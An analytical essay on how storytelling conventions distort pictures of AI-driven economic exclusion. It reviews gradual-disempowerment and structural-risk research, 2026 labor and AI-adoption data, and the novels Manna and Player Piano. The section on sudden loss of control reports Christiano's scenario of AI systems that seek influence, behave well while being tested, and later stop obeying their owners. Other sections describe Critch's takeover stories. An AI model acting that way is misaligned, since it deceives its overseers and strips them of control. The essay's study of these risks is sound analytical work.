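# How Storytelling Conventions Distort Fictional Pictures of Machine-Driven Economies

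## The claim that storytelling distorts pictures of an automated economy

Many people know the idea of a machine-run economy mainly from novels, films and television. According to one argument about AI risk, these stories mislead audiences about how people could lose their place in such an economy. A story needs a protagonist, someone to blame and a decisive event, so writers show machines pushing people aside suddenly and openly. The real process could be slow and consist of millions of uncoordinated business decisions.

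In the *Terminator* films, machines start a nuclear war on August 29, 1997, and the survivors live as fugitives. American workers' share of income, by contrast, has fallen over decades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), put the labor share, the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, at 53.0 percent for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest value since the series began in 1947. A broader measure, workers' pay and benefits as a share of all income in the country, peaked at about 58 percent in 1970 and had fallen to 49.6 percent by the same quarter, according to the Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, an article by Justin Lahart of the Wall Street Journal. It fell by an average of about 0.15 percentage points a year over those 56 years, though the fall has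 been steeper lately. The decline has no single date, and even the decade in which it began is uncertain. The Federal Reserve's Barr, in a speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), dated its start to 2001.

The labor share is a rough proxy for exclusion by machines. The Hindustan Times article lists several causes for its fall, including cheap computing power, imports from countries such as China, the rise of a few very productive firms, weaker unions and lower taxes on capital. Part of the fall is an accounting effect, because the Commerce Department counts the earnings of many partners in law firms and hedge funds as profit. Pay can also rise while the labor share falls. Since the end of 2000, hourly compensation has risen 25 percent after inflation, while output per hour has risen 66 percent. The decline illustrates what a slow exclusion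 might look like, but it does not prove that machines are causing one.

### Structural risk and other terms

A machine-driven economy is one in which machines do most of the work and make most of the business decisions. No country has one yet. Economic exclusion happens when people lose the income, bargaining power and influence that come from being needed as workers, buyers or decision-makers. It is broader than unemployment because it includes people who live comfortably on a public dividend but whose work and consent no firm or government needs. A measure of wages would miss their loss of bargaining power and influence. A narrative convention is a storytelling habit that audiences and publishers expect, such as including a hero, a villain or a climax.

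When Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) set out the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that people used a system unethically, most clearly out of malice, and accidents meant that a system behaved in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. A technology can also do damage by changing the incentives around it, even when it works as designed and nobody abuses it. Their historical example is the European railroads before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and this contributed to the outbreak and scale of the war.

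They also offer a rough test, which is to ask whether the danger would have shrunk much if one person had behaved differently. If it would have, the problem is a careless engineer or a malicious user; otherwise it is structural. They list labor displacement as a structural mechanism because AI can make it more and more attractive for firms to replace workers with capital. If one firm keeps its staff on principle, a competitor that automates can undercut it, and the industry may end up with about as many jobs as if the firm had automated too.

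### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the psychological part of this argument before anyone applied it to economies. Near the end of *Existential Risks*, a survey of the ways humanity could go extinct or permanently lose its potential, Bostrom (2002) asked whether people should trust their sense of which ones are realistic. If television, films and novels shape our intuitions about plausible futures, he wrote, then scenarios that make good stories will seem more familiar, and therefore more real, whatever their probability. He called this the good-story bias. As an example, he asked readers when they had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and without a successor. That ending may be much more probable than one in which human heroes beat back robot warriors, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". He concluded that anyone who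 believes in the bias may want to raise their credence in boring scenarios and lower it in dramatic ones, though he did not quantify the change.

The word "suppose" makes Bostrom's argument in that passage conditional. If fiction shapes intuitions in this way, then people should discount those intuitions. He cited no study in which films changed anyone's view of the future. He described the psychology of risk perception as a messy field and found the data on biases in estimating risk ambiguous.

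Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI risk, took up Bostrom's example in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) and added a different reason to distrust fictional futures. A forecaster can spread probability over many futures, but a storyteller can't write "I don't know" in place of the next scene and has to choose one future and fill in its details. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45 percent.

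All that detail makes a story improbable, and Yudkowsky expresses the improbability in bits. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities still open. He treats the future of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a proposition of 100 bits, or one possibility among 2<sup>100</sup>. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would leave four possibilities, and at that point it would make sense to ask whether this one is true. Someone who starts by asking "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped nearly all of the evidence needed to single out that future. The figures are only illustrative, but the reasoning applies to any detailed scenario, including one that an analyst writes.

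Yudkowsky also argues that a film can influence the reasoning of people who know it is fiction. He observes that viewers of *The Terminator* did not hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997. Yet when he raises the prospect of a very smart AI, people object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another Earth-like planet. The film is "not believed, but it is available", so they use it as a historical case. Yudkowsky caught himself doing the same. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has very advanced technology but does not seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was defending a fictional character's abilities.

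This is a mistake because an observation supports a theory only when it is more likely if the theory is true than if it is false, and Vinge was free to make Blumenthal weak whatever such technology would really do. At most, the choice is evidence of Vinge's own opinion, as Yudkowsky accepts. He gives less support for his view of how strongly films sway judgment. He relies on conversations he has had and draws an analogy with findings that glimpsing a single word can shift people's probability estimates, but he cites no experiments on films.

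For both Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in these passages, films make catastrophe too slow and the fight too even. The scenario Bostrom describes as neglected is extinction without warning. Yudkowsky objects that *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies winning after a long struggle, when a superintelligence might win at once. People who apply the good-story bias to a machine-driven economy draw nearly the opposite lesson, that films make change look too sudden. The two lessons are compatible, because an instant extinction and a fifty-year decline both make poor films. But the bias alone gives no reason to favor the slow scenario over the instant one, so any such reason has to come from an argument about economies.

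### The argument as a chain

Put in terms of a machine-driven economy, the argument runs as follows:

1. Narrative conventions shape stories about machine-driven economies.
2. As a result, the stories give a lopsided picture of economic exclusion.
3. That picture shapes what people expect to happen in the real economy.
4. People with these expectations misjudge structural risk.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Writers may break the conventions, or they may write a sudden takeover because they expect one. The conventions may be strong and the picture still accurate, if machines would in fact displace people abruptly. No survey of films can settle that link, because judging the picture's accuracy requires some knowledge of how automation would actually unfold. Audiences may also enjoy a film and keep the expectations they had before. And people with wrong expectations might still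 judge the risk tolerably well, for instance because the officials responsible for employment read statistics, or because rules that legislators adopt out of fear of a rogue machine happen to slow displacement as well.

A reader who gives each of the four links an 80 percent chance, granted the ones before it, should give the whole chain 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 percent. The chain can therefore be more likely false than true even when every link sounds plausible. But later links can hold even if an early one fails. If conventions turned out to have little influence, stories could still be lopsided for some other reason, such as what looks good on a screen, and the later links would be unaffected. Each link needs its own evidence, and it makes sense to check them in order.

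### Speed, visibility, culprits and reversibility

"Lopsided" can mean several things. People who contrast the takeover in films with a slow exclusion tend to conflate four features of the change: how fast it is, whether people can see it while it happens, whether someone is to blame, and whether anyone can undo it. These features vary independently, as a few cases show. One case is what Bostrom calls a "whimper", a future in which an advanced civilization drifts gradually but irrevocably away from the things people value. In his main example, those who spend resources on anything unproductive lose ground to competitors who do not.

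| Case | Speed | Visible at the time | Culprit | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War in the *Terminator* films | One day | Yes | The machines | In part: survivors fight back |
| Bostrom's extinction without warning | Sudden | Not in advance | Not necessarily | No |
| Bostrom's whimper | Slow | Open | None: competition is enough | No |
| Fall in the US labor share | Decades | In statistics, hardly in daily life | None agreed | Unknown |

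People often confuse how fast a change happens with whether its causes are structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. The slope steepens slowly, though the avalanche takes seconds. Their railroad example also combines a slow buildup with a sudden event. A sudden collapse of human employment could therefore have structural causes, and evidence that it would be sudden would not by itself show that the films are right about who caused it.

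The government publishes the labor share every quarter, but an employee whose pay has risen a little faster than prices has no personal experience of its decline. Bostrom distinguishes between losing out relatively, when a group's holdings become a smaller and smaller fraction of a total, and losing out absolutely, when the holdings themselves shrink. American workers as a whole have so far lost out in the relative sense, which is much harder to notice and to film.

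Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. A screenwriter would make those engineers the culprits, but if the company had replaced them, their successors would have worked under the same pressure. Explaining harm by structural pressures can obscure responsibility, however. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, remarked in a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that "structural"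 suggests to him that no specific person or organization was in the wrong, whereas people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. People can be responsible for a harm even when it has no single villain. Legislatures, for example, chose to lower taxes on capital and could choose otherwise.

Reversibility probably matters most for judging risk, and a slow change is reversible only if the people losing from it keep the means to correct it. In the Hindustan Times article, Jason Draho of UBS Global Wealth Management expects limits to the fall in the labor share because at some point "politics start to push back". His forecast assumes that workers will still have political influence. Under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, people lose influence step by step as machines replace them in the economy, culture and the state, so they lose the ability to push back along with their jobs. Bostrom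 similarly argues that whimpers may take a long time to play out, but that near-term choices may determine whether anyone can still stop them.

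## How people could be excluded without any decisive event

Nobody has watched a machine-driven economy develop, so fiction about one can be judged only against a handful of written accounts of how it might develop, most of them by researchers who worry about AI. Some of these researchers think people could lose their place in the economy without a war, a coup, or any single day on which it happened. Much of the case that fiction distorts the picture depends on whether they are right.

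### How firms and governments could come to need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of gradual exclusion, starting with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting, but also without meaning to, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because they have never been without it.

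The change could start with single tasks. Earlier machines took over tasks too, but a person with a calculator still had to decide what to calculate. AI could take over the deciding as well, so workers who moved to a new job would find that a machine could do that one too. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to rivals that gave it up. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but have few such obligations for software. Expectations speed this up. A student who thinks machines will soon translate well has less reason to learn translation, and an agency has less reason to train her, so the agency ends up needing the machine.

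Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and most consumers get their money by working. If firms pay out a shrinking share of their revenue as wages, workers matter less as buyers, and firms turn toward whoever else has money to spend. Governments also collect less tax from wages, so they lose a reason to look after their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and therefore depend less on taxpayers. A government that collected its taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer have to worry, as even dictators do today, that officers might refuse an order.

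People could be excluded from culture as well as from the economy and the state. Ideologies that ruin their believers have usually died out with the believers' communities, but an ideology that AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on to each other could survive without human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the machines and paying everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend for their living on a government that needed little from them. Companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A country that held automation back on its own could fall behind others. They conclude that economies, states and cultures, which people expect to check one another, could instead weaken one another.

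The account is more convincing about wages than about the state. Workers whom nobody hires lose bargaining power almost by definition. The claim that governments neglect citizens they do not need relies on the example of oil states, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. Norway still taxes its workers, though, so it does not show how a government would treat citizens it did not need at all. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely their scenario is or how long it would take.

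Economic disempowerment can be relative or absolute, a distinction that corresponds to Bostrom's relative and absolute loss. In relative disempowerment, people may even grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities in an economy that looks rich.

### An illustration: wages double while labor's share shrinks

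Relative disempowerment could escape notice because total wages can keep rising while labor's share of income falls. Suppose, for example, that output grows 6 percent a year, and that labor's share starts at 60 percent and falls by 4 percent of its current value each year. Total wages equal output times labor's share, so they grow by just under 1.8 percent a year (1.06 × 0.96 = 1.0176).

| Year | Output | Labor's share | Total wages | All other income |
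|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60.0% | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 179 | 39.9% | 71 | 108 |
| 20 | 321 | 26.5% | 85 | 236 |
| 30 | 574 | 17.6% | 101 | 473 |
| 40 | 1,029 | 11.7% | 121 | 908 |

Wages rise in each of the forty years and roughly double, but labor's share of total income falls below 12 percent because other income, such as profits and rents, grows almost 23-fold. A worker who compares her pay with her parents' pay sees progress, and would notice that workers' share is shrinking only if she compared pay with output.

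The example depends on rapid growth. If output grew only 2 percent a year and the share shrank at the same rate as in the example, total wages would fall by about 2 percent a year and halve in 33 years, which workers would notice. At 6 percent growth, total wages start to fall only when the share shrinks by more than about 5.7 percent of its current size each year. A decline that is smooth for the country can still be abrupt for a person or a town, since electricians could be getting raises in the same year that translators lose their jobs.

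No decline on record has been this fast. Since 1970 the labor share of US national income has fallen by roughly 0.3 percent of its value each year, and at that pace it would take about five more centuries to reach 12 percent. Kulveit and colleagues describe labor's share of US output as remarkably stable at around 60 percent for over a century, and they do not claim that the decline has begun. The record lows of 2026 make that description harder to defend, though they come from other measures.

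### Competition without a culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes how competition between firms could create a "production web", a network of automated companies that supply one another. In his first version, technology firms sell software that helps managers make decisions. The software ends up doing most of the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing then trade mainly with each other, faster than banks and regulators can follow. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced their human workers, with generous retirement packages. People get cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that consumers have been harmed. Eventually the companies use up farmland and drinking water, and humanity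 dies out.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that automate to keep up. Because the ending is the same each time, he argues that the result does not depend on who takes which step. He calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even if one person wanders off or the leader changes. Such a process is emergent, meaning that many separate actions produce a large-scale pattern without anyone planning the whole. If Critch is right, shutting down one company or correcting one AI system would accomplish little unless the competitive pressure also eased.

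Every added detail makes a scenario less probable. Retelling the story also reduces this problem, because Critch needs only the claim that the three versions share. That claim is still strong, since all three require governments to fail. In the version with banks, some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated companies, stricter countries follow or lose influence, and by the time people demand a shutdown, achieving one would take a civil war.

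In his 2002 appendix, Bostrom outlines an "evolutionary whimper" in eleven steps, which gives a more general reason why governments might fail. The first four steps concern speed. Evolution need not lead toward anything people value, and the only reason human evolution looks as if it has stopped is that a human generation takes at least fifteen years or so. Machine intelligences, or human minds copied onto computers, could reproduce almost instantly and redesign themselves as they went, so selection among them would be fast. In step five, unproductive spending is a competitive handicap. Step six distinguishes relative from absolute loss, and in steps seven and eight the loss stays relative only if owners can enforce their property rights almost perfectly, even across space.

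Bostrom's last three steps consider a remedy. A society could tax the ruthlessly productive so that others could compete, but a society without the tax would eventually outgrow it. The remedy may therefore work only under a single decision-maker at the highest level, which Bostrom calls a singleton and which could be a democratic world government. He leaves open whether one will form. He calls the outline "a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments" and says it is not a rigorous proof. It concerns a civilization that may spread through space, so it supports the logic of competition but does not predict when jobs will be lost.

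In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019), a researcher who works on aligning AI systems with human intentions, explains why people might never agree that something had gone wrong. He observes that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police department's systems can reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime, and an investor's can increase her wealth on paper more easily than her control over resources. In his scenario, people at first notice the gap and correct the targets. As the systems grow more complex, people need machines to find the corrections by trial and error, and those machines also pursue something measurable. Investors still own profitable companies, but advisers who manipulate the investors control how the money is used.

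In Christiano's account, people actually get richer for a time, and educated observers have respectable arguments on both sides about whether life is improving. He expects populist demands for reform, most of them badly aimed. There may be no point at which "consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". Critch disagrees, and in his stories people eventually reach a shared understanding, though too late to act. Christiano's account is therefore further from the plot of a disaster film, because it lacks even the moment of discovery.

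The process these accounts describe is slow only by the standards of a film. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Critch, who saw a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually hand over the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He placed most of that probability on a handover between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. The process would then take a decade or two, much less than the forty years in the illustration above.

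### The case for a sudden loss of control

The second part of Christiano's essay describes a sudden loss of control. He argues that training can produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, because a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well while its makers are testing it. Such systems would behave usefully until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might set off a cascade in which one automated system after another stops doing what its owners intended. He also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and find that it has no effect. In both endings the change happens at an identifiable time, but years of gradual automation would have made it possible.

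Other writers also describe gradual change that ends in a sudden collapse. In the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's version, which Kulveit and colleagues summarize, AI slowly weakens economies and governments until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also says that gradual loss of control lacks a single defining event, yet describes smaller disruptions building up until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. If these accounts are right, a film that showed only the collapse would misrepresent its cause but would be right to include it.

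Christiano thinks that failure will probably look different from the popular image of one powerful system that surprises its creators and overwhelms everyone. But he assumes that many firms and governments will be using AI widely by the time it happens, which becomes less likely the faster the technology advances. With fast enough progress, the same problems would arise inside one AI laboratory, and his expectations would come closer to the popular image. Anyone who expects very fast progress can therefore accept all of his reasoning and still consider the stereotyped catastrophe plausible.

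The usual argument for very fast progress is that AI systems could do AI research, so better systems would produce still better ones and the time between improvements might shrink. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling in some measure of capability takes twelve months and each later doubling takes 70 percent as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take about 39 months, and the last five would take less than six. If instead each doubling took 10 percent longer than the one before, because the easy discoveries came first, ten would take about sixteen years. People who expect a takeover within months and people who expect a slow exclusion may agree on nearly everything except the ratio between one doubling time and the next.

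Economic exclusion could also happen quickly. In Critch's "flash economy", a company releases software that lets programs negotiate deals and earn money on their own. By day 150 these programs have business arrangements with almost every major company. During the first year they hire carpenters, and then build robots, to put up free houses, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by month twelve. Some run news sites that select stories to keep the public pleased. In the second year they begin to cover the Earth with factories. Most people welcome the change until it is irreversible, so the exclusion is hard to see. Nobody attacks anyone for most of that time, although armed drones visit some heads of state.

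Wages could also collapse abruptly even if automation proceeded steadily. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the work of economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the fraction of tasks that machines cannot do falls to zero in a fixed time. Wages in the model rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. A plausible reason is that cheap machine output makes human work more valuable while many tasks still need people, but once few such tasks remain, too many workers compete for them. The smooth decline in the illustration above is therefore one of several possible paths.

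Sudden scenarios are also more plausible in one respect, because they require less human failure. A slow exclusion happens only if voters, courts, unions and governments fail to correct it for ten or forty years, while a takeover that lasts weeks requires only that they be unprepared. But a takeover also requires a system that is much more capable than any rival and can act on its own, whereas a slow exclusion requires only that many firms keep buying what works. It is reasonable to be unsure which conditions are harder to meet.

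### Owners, buyers and voters

An economist might object that all these accounts leave out the people who own the machines. In the illustration, the 908 units of non-wage income belong to somebody. An automated firm that works as intended still pays its shareholders, and it is not obvious why its efficiency should hurt them. If pension funds and ordinary savers own enough of the shares, people can stop working and live well. The objection is a good one, but that income protects people only as far as they own something. Someone with no shares and no employable skill has only a claim on the state.

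Ownership may also confer less control than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite its strong starting position. The aristocrats' loss was relative, though, and many of them stayed rich for generations. They also lost power to other people, not to machines, so the precedent gives weaker support to Christiano's fear that owners would lose control of their property to their own automated advisers.

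Total production can grow while households buy a shrinking share of it, because output also goes to investment and government purchases. The objection that firms will run out of customers if they replace their customers' jobs therefore applies to a single firm's sales, but not in the same way to a whole economy. Critch's companies sell mostly to one another, and Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that directs almost all its activity to running AI systems. Someone would still have to own or authorize that spending, and in Critch's story nobody with authority over the companies understands what they are doing.

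Some customers also want a person to do the work. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, a trade publication's survey report, 23 percent of small businesses said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a human. Economists also note that people can keep jobs even when machines are better at everything, as long as machines are scarce and their owners have more valuable uses for them. On that argument, people would earn some wage, but it might be too low to live on. Kulveit and colleagues cite Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who considered whether competition from rapidly multiplying AI systems could make basic necessities unaffordable.

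The most serious objection comes from law and politics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers to their own exclusion. He expects people to resist, citing examples from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. Countries also differ, and the European Union, with its tradition of social insurance and workers' rights, may absorb the shock better than the United States. Jedlička therefore expects many possible paths, including reversals.

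His history supports both sides, since he grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. They had some leverage because employers needed them for other work, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which employers would not need workers. The outcome probably depends on timing, because workers can win lasting rules if they organize while firms still need them, but may have little left to withhold if they wait until a decline is obvious.

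Jedlička suggests that change could also be sudden because people act on what they expect, as when panicked depositors ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money. If large groups came to expect exclusion, they might fight over it before machines could cause it. He calls such a break a social singularity, as distinct from a technological one. Fiction could contribute to it by shaping what people expect.

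### Adoption and employment figures in 2026

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks on topics that include whether they use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Simon Willison (2026) charted six-round averages by firm size from the results published on October 22. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7 percent reported using AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 33.5 percent of those with 100 to 249 employees, 27.9 percent of those with 50 to 99, and 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49. The share has risen steadily since February in every size group charted.

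These lines can't be joined to the earlier ones because the Bureau changed its question. Until late 2025 it asked only about AI in producing goods or services, and by September of that year between 7 and 13 percent of firms, depending on size, said yes. In November 2025 it began asking about any business function, so anyone who overlooked the change would see a sudden leap in AI use. The survey is also easy to misread as showing a decline. In September 2025 Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart of it that seemed to show large companies using AI less. When Willison redrew the chart a year later, it showed a steady rise.

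The Census Bureau released another round of its Business Trends and Outlook Survey data on November 19. The survey represents nonfarm businesses that have employees, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026). A company that replaced its last employee with software would drop out of that population, so the survey would miss the most completely automated firms.

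Other surveys report very different levels of AI use, mostly because their respondents differ. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms use AI. The Goldman Sachs survey reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covered 2,473 owners who had gone through the bank's training program, so its 86 percent figure is a poor guide to small businesses in general.

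These surveys agree more closely about jobs. Nine in ten executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent on average, while employees expect it to increase employment by 0.5 percent. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84 percent of owners who use AI reported no change in their workforce, 6 percent had cut staff and 5 percent had added some. Large job cuts in 2026 would be hard to reconcile with these answers, though executives may not know, or may not want to say, why a department has shrunk.

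Jobs can also disappear without anyone experiencing an event. In the PYMNTS survey, firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off. Workers know when they have been laid off, but a person whom a firm did not hire usually never learns of the decision. The survey comes from a trade publication and relies on firms' own reports, but its result fits with a study of employment by age.

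In an August 2026 update to "Canaries", a Stanford study of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs 19 percent below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". Firms that stopped hiring beginners while keeping experienced staff would produce such a gap, but so could other changes that affected the same occupations at the same time, and the gap alone is not enough to tell which caused it.

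The adoption figures and the employment gap cannot show whether exclusion would be gradual. In Kulveit and colleagues' model, wages grow before they collapse, so healthy wages today are consistent with a long decline, an abrupt one or none. Adoption can also rise smoothly for years before a takeover. The figures do show that AI had not caused mass unemployment by late 2026, even though many firms already used it.

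Better evidence would measure control as well as jobs. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of output that AI produces, as a category separate from labor and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. A firm could employ as many people as before, and pay them more, while AI systems took over more of its major decisions.

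## Why stories need a human at the centre

A novelist writing about economic exclusion needs a character, whereas an economist could track it by counting the corporate decisions that machines make. Most novels and films have a focal character, whose perspective the reader follows. She wants something, so the reader has an outcome to hope for. She knows only part of what is happening, so the reader can be surprised along with her. She can also act, so later events follow from her choices.

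An economy is an awkward subject for a story because it has no desires or point of view. The novelist has to turn a change in averages into an event in one person's life, and most lives contain no such event. Suppose that machines permanently displace one worker in a hundred each year. A worker picked at random would have about a 90 percent chance of keeping her job for ten years (0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.904), and a novel about a worker who kept her job would show little about displacement. So the novelist picks someone from the other tenth. That makes sense for a novel, but a reader who takes the character as typical will overestimate how fast the change is.

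The character also has to be present when things happen. A writer can make a scene from a dismissal, which involves two people and a conversation, but not from a job that a firm never fills. The plot must also make the character matter, even though the premise is that people no longer do. A character whose choices rescue the economy contradicts that premise, while one whose choices change only her own life reduces the economy to a backdrop. Two novels written half a century apart handle these difficulties differently.

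### A burger worker's view: *Manna*

Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) follows Jake, who works for a fast-food chain called Burger-G. The chain installs software, also called Manna, that tells employees through headsets what to do at every moment. Brain opens the story by dating the start of the "robotic takeover" to May 17, 2010, at a single restaurant in Cary, North Carolina. National and private changes coincide again when Jake qualifies as a teacher, and expects his first job free of the software, in the same year that computer vision matures. Jake calls this a funny coincidence, but it is convenient for Brain because it lets him tell the history of an industry through one man's graduation.

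Between those dates the change is gradual. At first the software schedules shifts. Version 2.0 phones employees to remind them to come in, version 3.0 can fire them, and version 4.0 hires outside contractors and compares each worker's speed with an industry average. The companies' systems also exchange performance records, so a worker fired for lateness can hardly find another job. Employees therefore stop refusing when the software calls them in at ten minutes' notice, and the printed schedule becomes irrelevant. No official statistic measures whether people can turn down a shift, but a reader of *Manna* sees Jake gradually lose that ability.

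Jake's position also lets Brain show why a worker might not object at first. When Jake and his mother shop at a store that uses the software, the floors are spotless, the shelves are full, and someone comes to help within about a minute. Jake's friend Brian, who works there, walks six or eight miles a day and never meets a colleague. A chart of wages would show what people lose as workers but not what the same people gain as customers.

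The chapter's most important economic claim is about the software's effect on wages. Most employers of low-paid workers use Manna or something like it, so a worker's alternatives are the minimum wage or nothing, and plenty of unemployed people would take her place. This explanation is structural because it does not depend on a cruel manager. But Brain can give it only by having Jake stop narrating events and lecture. A teenager with a headset could not know that the software manages about half of the country's workers. The older Jake who tells the story does know, and he describes the labor market in general for several pages in which nothing happens to him.

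Jake can't see some things that matter to the argument. Software that measures every worker's speed should help a rival chain find the fastest ones and offer them more, so wages would stay at the minimum only if workers were very plentiful or employers avoided competing for them. Brain's story includes the unemployment, but no character works in the offices where firms would make such offers. Brain covers the software's spread from one chain to every restaurant and store in a few sentences, and Jake says little about why voters and legislators put up with the blacklist.

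Brain also gives most of the drama to the rarest cases. He describes at length how the software sends one late employee to the back of the restaurant, where a guard in black waits, and reads him three pages of termination terms. Jake then reports in a couple of sentences that people who expected to be late again phoned in and quit. These resignations must have been far more common than the escorted firing, but readers will probably remember the firing better.

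Brain was aware that films shape what people notice. In the third chapter of *Manna*, a character points out that nobody thinks of the software as a robot, because people expect robots to look like C-3PO, the golden android in *Star Wars*. Bostrom and Yudkowsky make much the same complaint about stories.

In the later chapters, Jake has to travel to stay where things happen. By the fourth chapter he lives in a welfare dormitory made of terrafoam, a cheap fired-clay material, and robots have put up the building next door in a week. Two women then arrive with a catalog for the Australia Project, a society that shares the output of its machines, and fly him there because his father had bought him a place through shares in it. Jake doesn't defeat anyone or save the people he leaves behind, so Brain largely keeps to his premise that individuals have lost their influence. But this leaves Jake mostly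 passive, and the other dormitory residents have no reason to expect a rescue like his. Widerquist, who reviewed the book and has long written about basic income, calls it essentially a thought experiment about two ways a society might respond when machines do nearly all the work. Jake's move from one society to the other lets Brain compare them without leaving Jake's point of view.

### A manager's view: *Player Piano*

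Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), begins after most of the displacement has happened. During a third world war, American managers and engineers learned to run factories with almost no workers because so many were away fighting. Ten years after the war, machines make the goods and a giant computer, EPICAC XIV, calculates how much of everything the country needs. People who have no other income and whose test scores do not qualify them for the elite can join the army or a public works corps. They have houses, appliances and insurance, but they no longer feel that anyone needs them, so the novel is a better picture of economic exclusion than of poverty.

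The focal character for most of the book is Paul Proteus, the 35-year-old manager of the Ilium Works in upstate New York. Vonnegut divides the town by income and status, with managers and engineers on one side of a river and nearly everybody else on the other. Paul crosses the bridge to buy whiskey for a friend and meets Rudy Hertz, an old machinist, in a bar. Years earlier, Paul and two other young engineers had recorded the movements of Hertz's hands at a lathe, and the recording now runs as many lathes as the plant needs. Hertz recognizes him and is delighted. Vonnegut condenses the replacement of a whole trade into one meeting between a machinist and an engineer who copied his skill.

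Paul shows the reader how the engineers think, which a displaced machinist could not have done. They are mostly decent, believe they have raised everyone's standard of living, and are nearly as dependent on the machines' judgments as the people across the river. One of them, Bud Calhoun, invents a device that does his own job and is promptly out of work. Paul's doubts show that a manager can dislike the system and still be unable to change it. When he quits, the factory keeps running, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk would predict.

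The same viewpoint leaves out the lives of most of the population. Paul knows the far bank of the river as a visitor, and the people who explain its grievances to him are a minister and a former engineer. The novel treats displacement as a problem for a manager's conscience and covers the years in which it happened, and the riots that followed, in a few lines of background.

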